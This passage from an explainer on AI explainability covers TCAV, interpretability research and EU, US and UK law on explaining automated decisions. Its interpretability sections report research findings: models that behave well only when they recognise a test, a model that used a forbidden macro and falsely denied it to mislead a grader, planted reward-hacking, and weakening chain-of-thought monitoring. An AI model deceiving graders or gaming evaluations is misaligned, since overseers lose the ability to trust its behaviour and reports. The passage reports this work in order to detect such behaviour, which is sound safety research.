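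To find out whether stripes matter to a network's idea of a zebra, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Thirty or so examples of a concept can be enough. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the stripes direction. She then takes photographs of zebras and calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score:

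sensitivity = ∇h · v

Here ∇h is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, and v is the stripes direction. Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (0.8, 0.6). For one photograph, the zebra score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first neuron's activation and falls by 0.2 per unit of the second's. The sensitivity is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, which is positive, so the photograph counts toward the TCAV score. If 85 out of 100 zebra photographs count, the score is 0.85.

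Any set of pictures produces a direction, even a random set, so a single high score could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times, each time contrasting the concept's pictures with a new random batch. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the score expected of a meaningless direction. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The second is more worrying, because a network that recognises dogsleds by their dogs may miss a sled without any.

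A high TCAV score does not show that the effect is large, because TCAV counts how often the network's zebra score rises and ignores by how much. It also does not show that the network needs stripes to recognise a zebra. The direction may not represent the intended concept either. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the executives' suits and ties. TCAV can test only the concepts that somebody thinks of, so in the pneumonia case someone would have had to suspect asthma first.

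### Whether explanations help people catch errors

In a 2023 study of 457 American hospital clinicians, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explaining an AI model's predictions with heat maps improves diagnosis. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps of the chest X-rays accompanied them. The researchers also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, but the difference between the two could be due to chance.

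The clinicians' results conflict with the DARPA program's earlier report that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. The clinicians' task is closer to how a hospital would use explanations, but the study tested only one kind, X-ray heat maps, which may be a poor one.

A more recent experiment, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests part of the reason. It measured whether people could use explanations to predict an AI's decisions, which is a different skill from catching its mistakes but probably helps with it. The 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A highlight on each graph was meant to show which stretch the AI had used. Depending on the group, it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted 20 more decisions without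 feedback.

People predicted less accurately when explanations were 70% correct than when they were 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did well, and some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. People's ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only in the group with fully correct explanations. Outside a laboratory, users don't know how correct their explanations are. Explanations need to be more faithful, but on this evidence that won't be enough.

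### Amodei's argument

A feature attribution for a chatbot might show which words in a question influenced the next word of the answer. It would not show whether the model was following a plan, or why. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by explaining a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known case for it in an April 2025 essay. The argument of Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* runs roughly as follows:

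1. Developers grow generative models more than they build them. They choose the design, the data and the training method, but nobody programs the behaviour, so nobody can say precisely why a model chose one word over another.
2. This ignorance makes serious risks hard to rule out. Training might produce a model that deceives people, and observing its behaviour is an unreliable way to find out, because a deceptive model may behave well when watched.
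3. Recent research shows that people can understand the insides of these models.
4. AI is advancing faster than this research. Systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, while a reliable "MRI for AI" might take 5 to 10 years.
5. Deploying such powerful systems while knowing nothing about how they work is basically unacceptable.

He concluded that companies and universities should put more resources into interpretability research, that governments should make AI companies disclose their safety practices, and that limits on chip exports to China could give that research more time. Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

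Researchers have found that most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate the mixture into "features" that people can usually understand. Anthropic found over 30 million features in a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers also traced how features combine. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which helps to produce "Austin". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

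His point about deception is the strongest part of the argument. His claim that opacity keeps AI out of mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations, is weaker. Readable models often do as well on credit data, as Rudin argued, so a lender has little need to interpret a neural network. By his own dates, the full MRI would arrive between 2030 and 2035, years after the systems it was supposed to check, so only the more modest 2027 goal could come in time.

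### Two teams change course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the field's progress towards that goal, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which never reproduced a network's activations exactly, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. They had also expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team did find autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It also doubted that readable models would become cheap enough for the frontier, although Steerling-8B has since weakened that objection somewhat.

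Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it could recognise a test and behave accordingly. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to being tested, similar to a TCAV concept direction but derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had repaired the safety test with only a rough idea of what was happening inside the model.

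This supports Amodei's view that looking inside a model can reveal what its behaviour does not. It also suggests that checks can be useful even without a full understanding of the model. But a check that works on one known problem is far from one that would reliably find most problems.

### Translating activations into English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant to find problems that nobody has specified in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction. The pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation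 and 1 is perfect.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The English descriptions indicated that the model had inferred, well before it answered, that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro in its code after being told not to, then added a line stating that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

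The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without writing so. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The rate fell when they made the tests more realistic and rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. This is decent evidence that the descriptions reflect something real, but it doesn't show that the percentages are accurate.

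The descriptions often contain false statements, such as a mention of a Korean king who appears nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no such way to check claims about what the model was computing.

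This method resembles Lipton's example of one model explaining another's moves in a game. The reconstruction step is an improvement, because a description unrelated to the activation would be useless for rebuilding it. Still, the model that writes the descriptions is itself a black box, and it may add plausible inferences of its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. When they edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the change back into the model being explained, the rhyme changed about half the time. Each activation takes about 500 words or word-pieces to describe, so applying the method to everything in a long transcript is impractical.

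### The state of the 2027 goal

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities. Its main aim had long been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words and tracing it to its cause.

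One reason is that written reasoning may be losing its value as a safeguard. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will have to get more of their evidence from activations. Lindsey also cited real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. As recently as 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception in truly real-world conditions.

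The need he described has therefore become more pressing, but two leading teams no longer aim for the complete understanding that once seemed the way to meet it. His 2027 goal is still open. Judging it would require knowing what share of a model's problems the tools find, and nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model. The closest researchers can come is to plant a problem and test whether the tools help find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were graded. Agents that could read the English descriptions sometimes found the root cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But when agents could search the right part of the training data, a simple text search worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

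The most optimistic recent case comes from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped establish the idea of superposition and now thinks it was largely a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that neurons which seem to do unrelated jobs usually began with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses he classified had one main job and that only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found just 1.7% of neurons interpretable. If he is right, researchers can study a network's own parts directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

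Tools for reading those internals are also improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a method that uses one simple linear calculation per layer to extract the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. In their preliminary tests, it identified the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary also cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This conflicts less than it seems to with Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of neurons whose job a person can name. To explain a model's decision, researchers would also have to know how millions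 of those neurons acted together to produce it.

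## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

A rejected loan applicant cannot run LIME on the lender's model because she has no access to it. She depends on the lender to explain the decision, either by choice or because the law requires it. The best-known such law is the GDPR, but lawyers disagreed for most of a decade about whether it contained a right to an explanation.

### The dispute over the GDPR's wording

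Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 and 14 also require the organisation to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" around the time it obtains their data. Article 15 lets people request the same information later.

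The law mentions explaining a decision only in its preamble, not in any of these articles. Recital 71 lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital is not binding by itself.

In 2016, the Oxford researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a "right to explanation", letting people ask why an algorithm had made a particular decision about them. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi published a rebuttal the following year that distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it decided one case. A lender gives the general kind of explanation if it says that its score depends on income, debts and payment history, and the specific kind if it tells an applicant that it rejected her application because she missed two payments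 in March.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought the GDPR guaranteed only a general explanation of how an automated system works. Article 22 lists safeguards for automated decisions, and an explanation is not one of them. Organisations must provide the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before they make a decision, so it cannot include the reasons for that decision. Article 15 uses the same words, so the three read it the same way.

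Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied, also in 2017, that information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can use it, at least to exercise her other rights under the GDPR. Those rights include contesting the decision, which is hard without knowing the reasons for it. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated. Anyone who knows exactly how a system works, and what data it had about a person, can usually work out why it decided her case as it did.

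The rebuttal was convincing about Articles 13 and 14 but less so about Article 15, because people can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when there is something specific to explain.

### Two rulings on credit scores

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has since ruled twice on the question. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it only sent scores to lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

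The judges disagreed, holding that a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also worried about a gap in the law. If the bank were treated as the only decision-maker, it alone would have a duty to provide information that only SCHUFA held.

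Calculating such a score is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the German court still had to decide whether the country's scoring law was a valid exception. Under the ruling, lenders may also be able to avoid Article 22 by treating a score as one consideration among many, and so not drawing strongly on it.

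The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt directly with explanations. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent also showed that she had very good credit, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

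An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court said the agency should give her the formula, the data and values it had used for her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check its account. The court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

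The CJEU held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. However complex the system is, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a form the person can understand. A formula or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

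The CJEU's position is much closer to Selbst and Powles's than to the rebuttal to Goodman and Flaxman. The court gave a similar reason, that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement. The first explanation CK received was apparently unfaithful, and she could tell only because it plainly contradicted the refusal. An applicant who received a plausible but false explanation would probably never find out.

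Under the CJEU's compromise on trade secrets, an organisation that wants to withhold something must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's rights and decides how much she may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The compromise lets at least one outsider examine the system, whereas the judges in the SyRI case never saw the risk model. The person herself may still have to rely on that outsider's assessment.

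### The smallest change that would have helped

The CJEU's suggestion resembles an idea from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They still denied that the GDPR created a binding right to an explanation, but thought organisations should give people explanations anyway. They proposed the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000, and that it would have approved her at £45,000.

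An ideal counterfactual changes the applicant's details as little as possible. To find one, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that makes the following quantity small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output she wanted. The first term penalises missing that output, and the search raises λ until x′ comes close enough to it. The second term, d, measures how far the altered data are from the real data:

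d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the inputs, such as income and debt. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people, so a change counts as small if differences of that size are common. This distance also favours changing only a few inputs, which makes the explanation shorter.

Suppose a lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income, subtracts three for every £1,000 of debt, and approves anyone with at least 21 points. An applicant earning £30,000 with debts of £8,000 gets 30 − 24 = 6 points, so the lender rejects her. She could have reached 21 with an income of £45,000 or with debts of £3,000. If the median absolute deviation (MAD) is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, the income change has a distance of 15,000 / 10,000 = 1.5 and the debt change 5,000 / 2,000 = 2.5. The lender reports the change with the smaller distance,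 so it tells her about income. If it had measured distance in pounds, it would have told her about debt, which she might find much easier to change. Wachter and colleagues recognised this problem and recommended giving people several counterfactuals.

The researchers tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights, too many for a student to make sense of. The first counterfactuals included impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. After the researchers restricted race to those two values, the counterfactuals for the black students included being white. One student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white.

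That is good evidence that the network treated race as a reason to predict lower grades. But as Wachter and colleagues pointed out, a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race had no effect, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

A counterfactual reveals little of the formula, so a company has less reason to object to providing one. It is also easy to understand, and guaranteed to be true if the company calculates it with the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues thought it could help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and it is most useful for the last.

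### Evidence that a decision was wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes contestability from recourse. Recourse means the steps a person can take to get a different decision next time, assuming the first was correct. Telling a rejected loan applicant to earn another £15,000 gives her recourse, but it is little help if the lender should have approved her in the first place.

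The applicant in the loan example may be in this position. Suppose £5,000 of her recorded debt belongs to someone else with the same name. Her real debts are £3,000, so she should have had 21 points and a loan. The counterfactual about income is still accurate, but it doesn't mention debt, so it gives her no reason to check the debt figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) likewise found counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect mistakes in data or computation.

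Freiesleben and colleagues argue that other standard explanations have a similar weakness. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval. That seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong somewhere, but it may be wrong about people slightly different from her and still have been right to reject her. A counterfactual showing that a nearly identical person would have been approved doesn't prove the rejection was wrong either. Any cut-off separates some people who are almost the same, sometimes for a good reason, as when a lender rejects a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

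If an explanation of a lender's model conflicts with an applicant's intuition about how the model should behave, the conflict proves only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case, even if her intuition is correct. Versions of this result have been proved for counterfactuals, LIME and a related method called Anchors, which finds a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the model's decision. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender could reasonably refuse to change its decision on the evidence of such a conflict.

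To see what would be better evidence, it helps to write down the lender's decision. It approves an applicant if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ is the data on file, p̂ is the model's estimate of the chance that she will repay, and τ is the lowest chance the lender accepts. The data may be wrong, the estimate may be wrong, or the data may leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a kind of evidence for each.

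If the data are wrong, the applicant can show the correct values and ask for the result they would have produced. To do this, she needs to see her file and try alternative inputs on the model. Huang and Grote also propose letting people query the model a limited number of times. The corrected result is the most persuasive of the three kinds of evidence, because a lender that trusts its model can hardly reject the model's output on the correct data.

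A wrong estimate is harder to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest training many models in the same way, varying only choices that nobody has a good reason to prefer, such as the random numbers used to start training. The resulting models form a Rashomon set, the concept Rudin used to argue that simple models often exist. Suppose 30 of 100 such models approve the applicant and 70 reject her. Whichever decision is correct given her data, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

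This is a useful warning that a decision was close to arbitrary, but it is weaker grounds for reversing the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The minimum can never exceed 50%, and it does not show which side is right. A lender could reply that most of its models rejected her. The disagreement is a better reason to have a person review the case.

When the data leave something out, the person can offer what Freiesleben and colleagues call overruling evidence. A student flagged by software for cheating might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts of the essay. Flagging the finished text may have been reasonable even if the student did not cheat. The model cannot take the drafts into account, so somebody has to read them and judge how much they matter. That costs money and partly defeats the purpose of automating the decision.

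Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all this. The right to give one's point of view fits well with overruling evidence, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU confirmed that people may check whether the data about them are correct. The claimed right to see how other models would have decided is more speculative. It rests partly on a passage in Recital 71 about minimising errors, and no court in these cases required anything like it.

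### Decisions with a human involved

The rights in Article 22 apply only when software decides alone, or when a human follows its score closely enough to meet the SCHUFA test. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, so it can apply even if an official considers the output before deciding. A person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

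Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that credit scoring therefore falls under the Consumer Credit Directive, which has its own right to an explanation. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the same reasoning probably leaves most fully automated decisions to the GDPR. Article 86 would then matter mainly for decisions in which a human takes a real part, such as an employer's choice among candidates ranked by software.

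It is not entirely clear whether people can use Article 86 yet. In 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III of the AI Act to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general starting date of August 2, 2026. But the test for whether a system counts as high-risk is in Chapter III, and an organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk until that chapter applies. Chapter III also contains the supplier's duty to tell its customers how to interpret a system's output. An employer might therefore have to give candidates an explanation more than a year before its supplier has to help it write one. The judges in the SCHUFA case were worried about a similar gap.

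The Act does not specify a method of explanation. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten common methods from 1 to 5 on properties that the Act seems to require. SHAP scored 5 for identifying the inputs that mattered, and LIME scored 2. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, scored 1 for stability, so similar applicants may get quite different explanations. The ratings are the researchers' expert opinions, revised from first drafts by ChatGPT, and do not show that any method complies with the law.

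Górski doubts that a technical explanation is enough. In one of his examples, an applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards her rejection. This may describe the model accurately, but she also needs to know whether the lender was allowed to count her age against her. Górski thinks the right to an explanation should include this legal justification. This is sensible, because an accurate explanation of an unlawful decision is useful mainly to someone who recognises that it was unlawful.

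### American credit notices

In the United States, rejected credit applicants had a right to know why long before machine learning became common in lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. This duty also applies when a lender closes an account or worsens its terms, and it holds whether a person or a computer made the decision.

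*Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the CFPB, the US federal agency responsible for consumer finance, explains what lenders that use complex algorithms must tell the applicants they reject. Under Regulation B, a lender must give the principal reasons for the rejection, not just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. These reasons must be the factors the lender actually used, even if they seem odd to the applicant, such as the age of her car. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

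The CFPB concluded that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give accurate reasons for its decisions, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The CFPB added in its circular that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for the most opaque models. This is close to Rudin's argument, although the CFPB did not require lenders to use interpretable models.

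For the applicant with the wrong debt on file, an American notice might work better than the European counterfactual. Debt lowered her score by 24 points, so the lender would probably have to list it as a principal reason, and she would then know to check the figure. Congress intended the reasons to help people correct decisions based on misinformation, according to the Senate report on the law, which the CFPB quoted. But she would not learn from the notice how much debt the lender would have accepted, so it is less useful for recourse.

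The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The consumer-law organisation NCLC (2025) counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day. The agency said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it would issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It did not argue that the circular had misread the law, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

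The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons. NCLC has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. The withdrawal probably weakens enforcement, because a lender with an opaque model now has less reason to fear that the agency will ask how it arrived at its reasons.

### Britain's six types of explanation

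Most of these laws leave organisations to work out what a good explanation contains. In 2020, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published detailed guidance called *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It describes six types of explanation:

| Type | What it tells the person |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in plain language |
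| Responsibility | Who developed and ran the system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | What data went into the decision and into training the model |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the person equitably |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, reliable and secure the system is |
| Impact | How the system may affect the person and society |

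Counterfactuals, LIME and SHAP mostly help with the rationale. Someone who wants to contest a decision may get more from two explanations that don't require anyone to understand a neural network: the data explanation, which could reveal a mistake in her file, and the responsibility explanation, which gives her someone to complain to.

The ICO's 2020 guidance was never binding, and part of the law behind it has changed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that let organisations automate more decisions, while keeping tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. After the Act became law in June 2025, the ICO marked the guidance as under review.
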